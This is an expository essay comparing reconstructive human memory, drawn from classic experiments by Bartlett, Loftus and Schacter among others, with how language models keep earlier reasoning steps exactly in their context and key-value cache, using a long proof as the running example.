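# Reconstructive human memory and exact context retention in language models

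## How long reasoning depends on memory, in people and in language models

Long reasoning depends on memory because later steps use the results of earlier ones. Suppose a person works through a long mathematical proof without looking back at her notes. At step 3 she shows that a number n is even, and at step 40 she uses that fact to rule out the last remaining case. By then she is no longer thinking about why n is even and relies on the result she worked out half an hour earlier. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work on the same problem by writing out forty steps before it answers. If it also writes "n is even" at step 3, its fortieth step can depend on that result in the same way.

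A person and a language model could write the same long argument, but the result of step 3 would reach step 40 in quite different ways. Describing the difference requires some vocabulary for both human memory and language models.

### What a proof needs from memory

The American philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes three kinds of memory, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives an example of each. One is experiential memory, in which a person recalls an episode of her own life as she lived through it, such as blowing out the candles at her fourteenth birthday party. Another is substantive content memory, which is closer to plain recall of a fact she did not live through, such as that the United States tried at least a dozen times to assassinate Fidel Castro. *Epistemology of Memory*, in the same encyclopedia, illustrates the difference by noting that people today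 can remember that Plato taught Aristotle but cannot remember Plato teaching him.

The remaining kind of memory in Burge's account is purely preservative. It keeps an earlier thought, together with its warrant, for later use and adds no premises about the past. A warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the believer can state it. People use this kind of memory whenever they draw an inference over a stretch of time.

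A proof also needs this kind of memory. If the prover showed at step 3 that n is even, she can simply use that fact at step 40. She doesn't have to relive the moment when she showed it, or add a line that reads "I remember showing that n is even, and my memory is usually good", which would put a claim about her psychology into a piece of mathematics. Burge writes that memory "supplies the propositions that serve as links in the demonstration itself", a passage David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith quote in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997). Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains the idea as a transfer from an earlier self to a later one, in which any original warrant comes along with the belief at the same strength.

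"Purely" describes memory's role in reasoning, and Burge accepts that memory can fail in that role. He argues that all reasoning that takes place over time relies on memory, but that relying on memory is different from using claims about memory as premises.

### What a chain of thought needs from the model

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In one run, called a forward pass, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. In an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be". The system picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model's context is all the tokens it can read when it produces the next one. In the proof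 example, the context includes the user's problem and whatever the model has written so far.

The computation uses a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, which the model's developers set during training and which all conversations with that model share. The weights hold the model's general knowledge, including what an even number is, but they contain no record of this attempt at the problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise distinguishes information in a model's parameters, or weights, from information the model gets by reading a given input. Anything the fortieth step uses from the third must therefore come through the input.

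This is why the written steps matter. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In the standard description, given in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026), the model produces each reasoning token from the original question and all the reasoning tokens before it. If each of the forty steps takes 25 tokens, then 900 tokens lie between the end of step 3 and the start of step 40, and each normally took its own forward pass. No pass lasts beyond the token it helps to produce, but the growing text and some stored results remain. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes this as a form of read-write memory, in which the model writes its state down as text and reads it back to continue.

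As a language model processes each token, it computes vectors, or lists of numbers, that later tokens will use. These include a key, which helps determine how much the token matters to a later one, and a value, which holds the information the later token takes from it. Recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the system stores them in a key-value cache. As Raschka explains in *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs*, the model computes and stores keys and values for the whole input, then computes new ones only for each token it adds and retrieves the earlier ones from the cache.

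At step 40, the model still has both the tokens "n is even" from step 3 and the vectors it computed when it processed them. Caching the vectors mostly saves time, since the same model could compute them again from the same text. The vectors are much less portable than the text. Anyone who reads English can use the written steps, but a system can reuse stored vectors for another request, as Raschka notes in *KV Cache*, only if the model, the tokens and their positions all match.

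### People rebuild, models replay

The usual way to state the contrast is that people rebuild the past when they remember it, while models replay it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is now that when people remember, they normally generate new content. The older view treated memory as an archive, from which people take out the same content they put in. In reconstructive recall, a person builds a new representation from partial memory traces (whatever an experience leaves behind that later remembering is produced from), general knowledge and the cues of the moment. Psychologists from Frederic Bartlett to Daniel Schacter have built up the experimental case for this. The case is clearest for memory of events, whereas someone at step 40 of a proof needs to remember a proposition. A rebuilt memory can also be perfectly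 accurate.

Some researchers who want to use language models to study human reading find that the models retain earlier text too well. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, write that earlier words become less available to human readers, whereas transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, keep a "perfect store" of them. A transformer can use the word "onions" from thousands of words earlier to predict its second appearance. Keeping the exact words or tokens, as opposed to their general sense, is called verbatim retention. For *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), researchers had to modify the transformer to make its access to earlier words weaken with distance.

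Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models. In one task, participants saw a series of digits and had to repeat it in order. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated up to twenty without error, even when told to act like a human participant. Scores became much more human-like when the researchers allowed the model only four short notes on what it had seen and made it answer from them.

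In this comparison, each digit disappeared after people saw it, while the models still had the digits in their context when they answered. This is something like comparing a closed-book exam with an open-book one. A mathematician with her written proof in front of her also has a perfect store, and she resembles the model much more than a mathematician working without notes does. The word "memory" can also make people and models seem more alike than they are. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms for language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use terms from the study of human memory as a vocabulary for design, but warn against reading them as evidence that the two kinds of memory are cognitively equivalent.

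### Why human proofs are a precedent at all

Philosophers writing about human proofs have already had to decide whether a conclusion can rest on steps the reasoner no longer has in view, and the same question bears on whether to trust a long chain of thought. Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, starts from Descartes's remark that we can know the last link of a long deduction connects with the first, even though we cannot take in all the links between them at once and only remember having gone over them. Descartes thought such deductions more open to error than direct insight, but still certain when they start from evident mathematical premises. Burge leaves certainty aside but agrees with the rest, and he holds that the knowledge is demonstrative and a priori, meaning that its warrant does not rest on sense experience.

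If relying on memory undermined a proof, nobody would know any theorem whose proof is too long to take in at a glance, which would rule out most of mathematics. A chain of thought has the same general shape as a long proof, since its late steps use early results without deriving them again. So if relying on memory does not undermine a person's proof, that is at least a first reason to think that relying on the context does not undermine a model's reasoning.

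The precedent concerns only how earlier steps stay available. Keeping a step available does not correct it if it was wrong when the model wrote it. Applying the precedent to language models also assumes that their steps are reasoning, which critics dispute. Millière and Buckner describe a deflationary camp that attributes the models' successes to memorization and shallow pattern matching.

The precedent concerns memory, which is where people and models seem to differ most. This difference raises two questions about the analogy.

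One question is whether relying on memory during long reasoning affects the justification of the conclusion. Burge's purely preservative memory keeps a thought and its warrant, but human memory may not do this. Christensen and Kornblith reject the view of memory as a "Hall of Records" and argue that a person's other beliefs help to sustain what she remembers. Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, holds that what survives is a trace from which the mind constructs a belief, though he allows that a short-term buffer may literally preserve experience while someone grasps a proof. If they are right, the unaltered text in a language model's context might look like a better case of preservation than human memory, though it is far from obvious that keeping a string of tokens preserves either a thought or its warrant.

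The contrast may also affect the claim that a single reasoner reached the conclusion. The woman who finishes the proof is clearly the woman who began it, and Burge thinks this matters to the reasoning, since she can rely on step 3 without re-deriving it partly because memory preserves it as her own step. The model runs 900 forward passes between step 3 and step 40, all using the same weights and the same growing record. That exact shared record might make the passes one reasoner. It might instead be like a notebook passed between people, since a different model could take over the text at step 20 and continue.

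### Exact storage, exact reading and exact understanding

The claim that models have exact memory runs together three claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

Exact storage means that the record of step 3 is still there, unchanged. An ordinary transformer stores its context this way largely by design. A token's key and value never change once the model has computed them, as Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* explains, and the tokens stay in place in the context. In practice, however, some systems drop or compress parts of the cache to save space.

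Exact reading means that the computation at step 40 gets what step 3 recorded, which storage alone does not guarantee. The model blends the values of many earlier tokens, giving some more influence than others, rather than retrieving a single line. If the model assumed at step 17 that n is odd and then abandoned the assumption, both the assumption and its retraction remain intact in the context, but a poor blend could give too much influence to the assumption. Although Wang and colleagues report perfect scores in their digit task, they also point out that a longer context does not guarantee that a model will retrieve what is in it.

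Exact understanding means that when the model uses words from step 3 at step 40, it uses them to mean what they established at step 3. A model could find the right line and still apply it to a different number that the argument also calls n. The text also may not determine how the model interprets it. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats reasoning tokens as a state that one computation leaves for the next, so a token's role depends on how the model decodes it, not on how a human would read it. On that view, most of the computation behind a step need not appear in the text.

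People can also remember a step's wording without understanding it, as when a student recites step 3 of a proof word for word with no idea why it holds. But people often understand a step after forgetting its wording. The prover may remember only the gist of step 3 and still use the result correctly at step 40.

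## Experiments on how people recall stories, word lists and events

Psychologists usually study memory errors by giving people something to remember and comparing each person's report with an exact copy of the original. The best-known experiments used a folk tale, lists of related words, films of car accidents and invented childhood events. In all of them, some people sincerely reported things they had never encountered. The experiments differ considerably in how strongly they encourage mistakes, which affects how much they reveal about memory in general.

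### Bartlett's folk tale

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, began his memory experiments around the time of the First World War and described them in his book *Remembering* (1932). His most famous material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of about 330 words. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet warriors in canoes, who ask them to join a raid. One of them agrees. During the fighting he hears the warriors say he is wounded, but he feels nothing and decides they must be ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett wanted to see how educated English readers would deal with a story whose events had no obvious rational order.

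Wagoner, in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, describes two procedures that Bartlett used with the story. In one, called repeated reproduction, a participant read the story twice at normal speed, waited about 15 minutes and wrote it out from memory. The participant then wrote it out again after longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years later.

The versions became shorter and more ordinary. Over half of the participants had changed the canoes to boats by their second attempt, and many had the young men fishing instead of hunting seals. The place names Egulac and Kalama changed and then disappeared. Participants either left out what puzzled them or found an explanation for it, which Bartlett called rationalization. One participant decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and said that this made the story easier to understand. Participants did not always notice their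 changes, such as the switch from seals to fishing, and an explanation that someone first offered only as a comment could appear in a later version as part of the story.

Most of the change appeared in the first version, which people produced only 15 minutes after reading. Their later versions largely kept to the same outline. In 1955, Kay read the original to his participants again after each attempt so that they could correct their mistakes, but their next versions still closely resembled their first. So at least some of the reconstruction seems to happen when a person first makes sense of the material, rather than while the memory is stored.

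In serial reproduction, each participant read the previous participant's version and wrote it out 15 to 30 minutes later, as in the game of telephone. This produced larger changes. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that flew out of the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit leaving the world, and in the last version he died. Bartlett also passed argumentative passages down such chains. Unlike stories, which tended to gain explanatory links as people retold them, these passages lost theirs and shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion.

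That result is closer to the case of a proof than anything about ghosts is, but it involved a series of people instead of one person returning to her own work, which can make a large difference. *Bartlett revisited* directly compared the two procedures using word lists. It reports that recall of the studied words stayed constant when one person kept recalling a list but fell markedly when the list was passed from person to person.

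Bartlett explained the changes with the idea of a schema, an active organization of a person's past reactions and experience. An English reader's schema for a folk tale might include boats, fishing and souls that leave the body at death, but not ghosts who go to war in canoes. He argued that a person who is remembering starts with a general impression of the material, such as that it is strange or "not English", and then builds up details that fit that impression. He used the phrase "effort after meaning" for the tendency to connect whatever we encounter with something we already know.

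Bartlett's method was loose, partly on purpose. He played down accuracy in his instructions because he thought people rarely aim at it in everyday life, and he preferred friends as participants because he could interpret their answers better. He printed whole versions of the story, with few counts and no statistical tests. Henry Roediger, a leading memory researcher, complained in 1997 that the book contained no true experiments. Wagoner replies that this criticism applies a later standard, and that averages would have hidden how one person's version changed over time, which Bartlett wanted to follow. This is a fair defence of printing whole versions, but it doesn't show whether people had misremembered the story or were just filling gaps to make it read better.

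### Replicating Bartlett's result

Gauld and Stephenson took up that question in 1967. They told participants to write down only what they were sure they remembered, found few errors, and concluded that errors came mainly from pressure to produce a complete and coherent story. But their participants wrote the story out immediately after hearing it, which left little time for forgetting. Wagoner points out that they also didn't count changes such as "boats" for "canoes" as errors. In an unpublished reply, Bartlett wrote that he had never called literal recall impossible and had said only that it requires "special constricting conditions".

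In some older experiments people recalled more with each test, while Bartlett's participants recalled less. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, attributed this difference mainly to the interval between tests. People who take several tests in quick succession tend to recall more each time, whereas people who wait a long time between tests forget.

Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed Bartlett's procedure closely. Participants studied "The War of the Ghosts" and recalled it after 15 minutes and again after a week. Those the researchers could still reach were tested again after six months. Some participants received loose instructions like Bartlett's, and others received strict ones. The researchers classified each part of the story as accurate, omitted, slightly distorted (reworded with the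 same meaning) or seriously distorted.

People recalled less of the story as time went on, and serious distortions made up a growing share of what they did recall. At the longer delays they also added statements that were not in the story. In the chart of these results in *Memory Distortions* (Van Selst, 2013), accurate recall never exceeds a quarter of the story, even after 15 minutes, and neither does serious distortion. The strict instructions made a difference at the first test but not a week later, which is hard to reconcile with Gauld and Stephenson's explanation.

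If accurate details fade faster than distorted ones, distortions make up a growing share of what people recall even when the number of distortions stays the same. A growing share therefore does not have to mean that people invented more as time passed. The added statements are better evidence that people were building something new.

Bergman and Roediger wrote that nobody had replicated Bartlett's result before them. Wagoner disagrees and describes a series of earlier replications, which memory researchers had apparently forgotten.

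Researchers still use the story. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, found that students who had only listened to it recalled it more accurately after sleep than after a period awake. Gillespie (2013), in *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, reports on twenty people who recalled it in pairs, which made part of the process audible in their discussion. Their changes to the story were comparable to those that individuals make. In one exchange that Wagoner quotes, a pair reached a correct detail by combining a suggestion with an objection. A man said that the two characters were hunting, his partner objected that they were looking for seals, and the man then settled on "hunting seals", as in the original.

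### The missing word

Word lists make this kind of error easier to count. A participant hears *door, glass, pane, shade, ledge, sill, house, open, curtain, frame, view, breeze, sash, screen* and *shutter*, then writes down every word she remembers. Many people write "window", which was not on the list. Psychologists call this the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, after James Deese, who used lists like this in 1959, and Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived and extended his procedure in 1995.

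In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people recalled the missing word for 40 percent of the lists. In a second experiment, with longer lists, people did so for 55 percent. The participants in the second experiment later had to say which words they had heard. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they had heard 81 percent of the missing words and 79 percent of the words that were actually on the lists. They often said they specifically remembered hearing the missing word, rather than just finding it familiar.

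The error also lasts. According to Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), people tested after a delay tend to recall the missing word more often than the words they studied. Memory for the studied words fades as usual, while false recall stays high or even increases. Repeated testing on the same list also tends to increase false recall. Van Selst notes that the effect weakens if people read the words instead of hearing them, or see pictures with them.

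There are two main explanations for why people remember the missing word. One is that each related word partly activates the idea of a window, and the person later mistakes this activation for a memory of hearing the word. The other, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people store the gist of the list separately from its exact words, and the gist lasts longer. The missing word fits the gist better than almost any word on the list.

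Researchers build each list so that every word is associated with the same missing word, and most of what people have to remember is not like that. Recalling the missing word, such as "window", is also a sensible error, since it shows that the person understood the list's theme. Remembering the theme would not be enough in a proof. If step 3 shows that n is even and the prover later remembers that n is divisible by 4, she will be relying on a premise she has not proved.

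### Misleading questions

The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found that the questions people answer after an event can change what they later report about it. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus and John Palmer, people watched films of car accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Their estimates averaged about 41 miles per hour if the question used the verb "smashed" and about 32 if it used "contacted".

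The verb might only have influenced people's guesses about a number. In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer asked 50 people the question with "smashed" and another 50 the question with "hit", and asked a third group nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether there had been any broken glass. There was none in the film. In Van Selst's figures, 16 people in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, against 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no question. The wording had affected answers about glass, which the speed question didn't mention, although 34 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group still answered correctly.

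In other experiments, researchers put a false detail into a question. Loftus showed participants a film with no barn in it, then asked some of them how fast a car was going when it passed the barn. A week later, about 17 percent of this group said they had seen a barn, compared with fewer than 3 percent of participants whose question had not mentioned one.

In a well-known study, people saw an accident at an intersection with a stop sign, answered a question that mentioned either a stop sign or a yield sign, and then chose which sign they had seen. *Reconstructive Memory* reports that 75 percent chose correctly after a question that matched what they had seen, and 41 percent after a misleading one. Guessing between the two signs would give 50 percent, so some of the misled participants must have preferred the sign they had only read about.

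The misleading question may have permanently changed participants' memory of the stop sign, or it may have left both signs in memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza tried to separate these possibilities in 1985 by changing the final test so that misled participants chose between the item they had seen and a new item that nobody had mentioned. If the misinformation had destroyed the original memory, they should have done worse than people who had received none, but they did about equally well.

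Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, later argued that in typical experiments of this kind, accepting misinformation plays a major role, damage to the original memory some role, and pure guessing little or none. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the right one is no longer in memory.

### Lost in the mall

In 1995 Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an entire event, rather than just change details of a remembered event, as misleading questions do. They gave 24 people descriptions of four events from their childhoods, supposedly all supplied by an older relative. Three of the events were real. The fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall as a small child, was made up. By the end of a written survey and two interviews, 6 of the 24 had reported a memory of getting lost.

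In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in Ireland with 123 participants and registered their analysis plan in advance. They excluded another 63 people because a relative said they might really have got lost. The interviewers pressed participants for details and encouraged them to imagine and speculate if they couldn't remember. The researchers found false memories in 15 percent of participants at the survey, 19 percent at the first interview and 35 percent at the second. The last figure is at the top of the 15 to 35 percent range that they had said beforehand would count as a successful replication.

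The 35 percent comes from researchers' judgements of the interview transcripts. They coded a memory as full if the participant substantially remembered the event and as partial if she remembered any part of it, however minor. Two people coded each memory and a third settled their disagreements, which were fairly common. Their agreement score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the false memories were partial. When the interviewers asked participants directly, only 14 percent said they remembered getting lost, and another 52 percent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. After the interviewers revealed that one of the four stories was false, 85 percent correctly identified it.

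At the second interview, the coders also found memories for more of the real events (87 percent) than participants claimed to remember (75 percent). The coders' low threshold for calling something a memory probably explains part of the gap between 35 and 14 percent.

In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin rechecked the transcripts of supposed false memories for six core details of the suggested event. On average, participants recalled fewer than two. Twenty percent of those with full memories and 58 percent of those with partial ones did not recall being lost. Andrews and Brewin also judged half of the reports to be potentially real memories and put the true rate of false memories at 4 percent. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply, rejects this figure and argues that if memory is reconstructive, false memories should contain remnants of accurate ones, along with general knowledge and speculation.

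| What counts as a false memory | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| Researchers code a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Researchers code a full memory | 8% |
| The participant says she remembers the event | 14% |
| The participant says she remembers it or believes it happened | 66% |
| Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

As the reply says, someone could build a false memory out of real pieces. But this makes the transcripts a poor test of the theory, since reports full of suggested details and reports with hardly any would both support it. Most of the 66 percent only believed the story, and it is reasonable to believe an older relative about one's own early childhood. The 14 percent who said they remembered the event are clearer evidence of false memory, though a few of them may have remembered a real event, because getting lost in a shop is common and relatives forget things.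 Murphy and colleagues found three participants who reported the memory from the survey onwards and kept to it after learning that the story was made up.

### Schacter's explanation

Daniel Schacter, a psychologist at Harvard, and his colleagues have tried to explain why memory would work in a way that produces such errors. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (Schacter, Norman and Koutstaal, 1998) brings together research on false recognition, as with the missing words, and on confabulation, in which people with brain damage sincerely describe events that never happened.

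In their account, the brain stores the sights, sounds, words and feelings of an event as separate features in different areas, with links between them. A cue reactivates some of the features, and these reactivate others until they form a whole. If the links are weak, or if several events share many features, the person may recall a feature from the wrong event. She also has to judge whether what comes to mind really happened or whether she only imagined or heard about it, and she can get this wrong.

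In 2007, Schacter and Donna Rose Addis extended the account to imagination with their constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. The future rarely repeats the past exactly, so someone imagining a dinner with a new colleague may have to combine the restaurant from one memory with the colleague's face from another. A system that can take events apart and recombine the pieces is much better at this than one that keeps every event as a complete recording, but it may also combine pieces wrongly when the person is trying to remember. On this view, some memory errors are by-products of a useful ability. Schacter (1999) had already made a similar argument about a wider set of failings, the "seven sins" of memory, which include forgetting over time and suggestibility.

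If remembering and imagining use the same process, people who lose one ability should tend to lose the other. After a motorcycle accident, Endel Tulving's patient K.C. could not recall a single episode from his own life, and when Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he could not say. In a 2007 study, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for remembering events, to imagine scenes such as lying on a beach. Four of the five gave poorer and more fragmented descriptions than healthy people did. But in 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues found that patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events about as well as anyone else. The extent of the damage may explain the difference, or the hippocampus may matter less for imagining than Schacter and Addis supposed.

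Schacter, Mieke Verfaellie and Dan Pradere found in 1996 that after studying lists of related words, amnesic patients were less likely than healthy people to falsely recognize the related word missing from each list. Apparently they remembered too little of the lists to pick up the theme. This fits the idea that false recognition depends on part of memory working properly.

In 2007 Addis, Alana Wong and Schacter scanned the brains of people who were recalling a past event or imagining a future one in response to a cue word. The two tasks activated many of the same regions, including parts of the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, especially once people were filling in the details. This overlap fits the idea that both tasks use a single process for recombining memories, but doesn't prove it, since both also involve picturing a scene and thinking about oneself.

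The most direct evidence that combining memories causes errors in them comes from a 2017 experiment by Alexis Carpenter and Schacter. Participants saw a person with an object in one setting and a different person with the same object in another setting. They then had to infer that the two people were connected through the object. After a correct inference, participants were more likely to mix up details of the two settings, for example by placing furniture from one in the other. This increase did not appear if the researchers tested the details before the inference, or if the participant failed to make it. People also combine earlier results when they work through a long argument, but Carpenter and Schacter tested memory for scenery, not for premises.

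### A computer model that rebuilds events

Eleanor Spens and Neil Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, turned such ideas into a working computer model. One part represents the hippocampus and can store a pattern, such as an image, after a single exposure. Another part, a generative network that learns slowly, represents the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and expands the numbers back into an image. It can also produce images it has never received.

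The hippocampal part replays its stored patterns, and the generative network trains on the replays. As the network learns what such images usually look like, it becomes able to rebuild a whole image from part of one. The hippocampal part then needs to keep only the compressed version and the details the network would predict badly, because the network can fill in the rest.

This saves space and produces errors like the ones people make, because the network fills gaps with whatever is typical. In Spens and Burgess's simulations, its rebuilt images drift towards the standard example of their category, and after learning lists of related words it often produces the related word missing from the list. Quite different systems could make the same errors, so the simulations can't show that the brain has this design.

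*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies a similar approach to Bartlett's story, "The War of the Ghosts", with the language model Mistral 7B in the role of the neocortex. The researchers compressed the story and trained the model on its own reconstruction from the compressed version. When they then gave the model the opening words, its continuation was even more distorted than that reconstruction. The model had to rebuild the story, as a person does, because the text was no longer in its context and whatever it still had of the story was in its weights, along with everything else it had learned.

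### How often ordinary memory goes wrong

The researchers mostly chose materials they expected to produce mistakes, so none of these error rates shows how often people misremember things in everyday life. Other materials produce fewer mistakes. Wagoner describes a 1959 study in which Paul added explanatory links to "The War of the Ghosts" and found that people remembered this version more easily and accurately than the original. People remembered a story about secretaries, with familiar characters and actions, even better. A proof is full of explanatory links, so someone who understands it may find it easier to rebuild correctly than a strange folk tale.

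*Memory Distortions Develop Over Time* reports a study somewhat closer to ordinary recall. Three days after the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial, researchers asked college students how they had heard the news, then asked again after 15 or 32 months. After 15 months, half of the recollections were highly accurate and 11 percent contained major errors. After 32 months, only 29 percent were highly accurate and more than 40 percent contained major errors. But this was a single striking piece of news, and the students had no particular reason to remember the details accurately. To find an everyday error rate, researchers would need a representative sample of the things people try to remember and a reliable record of each, which doesn't exist for most of life.

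Recall that contains errors can still preserve some of the original. A participant who writes that two young men went fishing in a boat has left out the seals and the canoes but kept the two young men and their trip to the river, which she could hardly have guessed from general knowledge. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) argues that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory supports the conclusion that remembering is inherently unreliable, and notes that he also gave examples of impressively accurate recall. One of his twenty participants still knew the proper names in the story after ten years. Fivush and Grysman describe people's memories of their own lives as a mixture of accurate traces and reconstructive schemas in *Accuracy and reconstruction in autobiographical memory*.

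How much each of these contributes probably depends on what a person is trying to remember. These experiments used stories, words, scenes and news, and none required people to remember a conclusion they had worked out themselves, together with their reasons for it.

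## How well people keep exact wording and their own reasoning

Someone working through a proof has to remember what she has just concluded and why. She understood each step when she took it, she usually needs it again within minutes or hours, and nobody is trying to mislead her. Studies of expert memory and of how people remember wording, ordinary events and their own arguments are closer to her situation than studies that use folk tales or word lists.

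### How quickly wording goes

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage they heard one sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage. The test sentence was identical, had a different meaning, switched between active and passive, or changed the form in some other way that kept the meaning. It came either immediately after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage.

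People were good at noticing every kind of change when tested immediately. After 80 syllables, less than half a minute of speech, they were close to guessing about changes of form but still good at noticing changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people store the original form of a sentence only for as long as they need to understand it, and then store its meaning.

Forgetting the exact wording of a statement would usually do a proof little harm, since "n is even" and "2 divides n" work equally well in a later step. But in mathematics a small change of wording can easily change the meaning. For example, "for every whole number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a whole number larger than every other" is false. Someone who remembers only that "there's always a larger number" has to work out again which of these she proved.

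Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which explains false recall of missing words by the fact that people remember gist longer than wording. Unlike Sachs, they hold that people store a verbatim trace and a gist trace in parallel, rather than storing the wording first and then replacing it with the meaning.

Verbatim and gist traces can lead to opposite answers. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* gives the example of someone who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" and is asked about "maple". Her verbatim traces let her reject it, but if she remembers only that she read some tree names, she may accept it. The theory also predicts that children will sometimes make fewer of these errors than adults, because memory for gist takes longer to mature.

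Researchers disagree about whether wording fades faster than gist. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* describes a study by Christiaansen that tested memory for a passage's main character, its paragraphs, the gist of its sentences and their exact wording. People retained some of these better than others, but all declined at about the same rate. This may be compatible with Sachs's result if most of the wording disappears in the first half minute, the period that matters most to someone in the middle of a proof, and the rest then fades at the normal rate.

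### Training for exact recall

People can keep exact wording for much longer if they train for it. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, spend years learning the texts syllable by syllable, partly by reciting the words in rearranged orders. Actors deliver long parts almost word for word. The psychologists Helga and Tony Noice found that actors learn their lines mostly by working out why the character would say each one in just that way, rather than by drilling the words. So even exact recall can depend heavily on understanding.

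Other oral traditions preserve the story but not the exact words. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers of long epic poems in Yugoslavia. Singers insisted that they repeated a song word for word, but the recordings differed considerably because the singers composed lines as they sang, using stock phrases and a familiar plot. A mathematician explaining her own proof for the second time is probably more like these singers than like a Vedic reciter, because she remembers the argument and puts it into new sentences.

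### How accurate ordinary recall is

People can forget most of the details of an event and still be right about the ones they report. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested memory for real events whose details they could check. The study had 74 participants, according to Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory*. Some took a 30-minute audio tour of art and other displays at Baycrest, a health centre in Toronto, and two days later described everything they could remember. Baycrest employees recalled a scripted procedure they had gone through one month to three years earlier.

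About 93 to 95 percent of the details people reported were correct, and this hardly varied with age or delay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age* reports that about 400 academics, including memory scientists, estimated the figure at around 40 percent at best when the researchers asked them. This supports the complaint that the close study of errors in memory research has made memory look less reliable than it is.

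Participants also forgot a great deal, recalling at best about a quarter of the experience. The conditions favoured accuracy. Participants could leave out anything they weren't sure of, and Diamond notes in *How accurate is our memory?* that there was no misinformation, no leading questions and no other event that people could easily confuse with this one. That last condition may well not hold for a proof, which can contain a dozen similar inequalities.

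A proof also tolerates fewer memory errors than a description of a tour. A prover can't leave out a result she needs, and her argument fails if any result it depends on is wrong. If she relied on ten remembered results, each with an independent 94 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right only 54 percent of the time. Her real chances could be much better, since she has understood the results and needs to remember them for a much shorter time.

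The order of reasoning steps also matters, because no step can depend on a later one. Baycrest's *Memory is Surprisingly Accurate* describes a related study by Diamond and Levine in which younger adults tended to remember the true order of events better than older adults did. Accuracy about the details did not decline with age in this way.

### How experts hold on to intermediate results

For tasks that last minutes, people rely on working memory, which keeps information available while they use it. Psychologists long thought that this depended on a short-term store that holds only a few items, and that long-term memory was too slow and unreliable to help. In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued that experts learn to get around this limit. In their theory of long-term working memory, experts quickly store intermediate results in long-term memory and link them to cues they can reproduce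 when they need the results.

*The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) describes how people trained themselves to remember very long strings of digits by giving the digits meanings, such as treating 4, 6, 4 as the start of a 46-minute time for a ten-mile run. It also describes a study by William Chase and Herbert Simon in which a chess master, a weaker player and a beginner saw positions for five seconds and tried to reproduce them. The master did far better on realistic positions but had virtually no advantage on random ones. Later experiments found that most interruptions did not harm chess players' memory or reasoning, and that long, demanding ones harmed them only a little.

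This is encouraging for proofs, which also consist of meaningful and connected material. But remembering a position is not enough to reason about it. In about 50 hours, Ericsson and Harris taught a woman with no chess experience to memorize positions, but this only helped her put the pieces back, not play. Chess players store positions in a form that helps them plan, which takes much longer to learn.

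What experts remember also depends on what they expect to need. Hambrick (1998), summarizing Ericsson and Kintsch's paper, compares people who calculate on an imagined abacus with a waiter who memorized dinner orders. The abacus users replace each intermediate result with the next and remember little of them afterwards. The waiter had to keep the orders apart until he served them, and he could still recall them well later. A prover who doesn't see at step 3 that she will need the result again may forget it, as the abacus users forget their subtotals.

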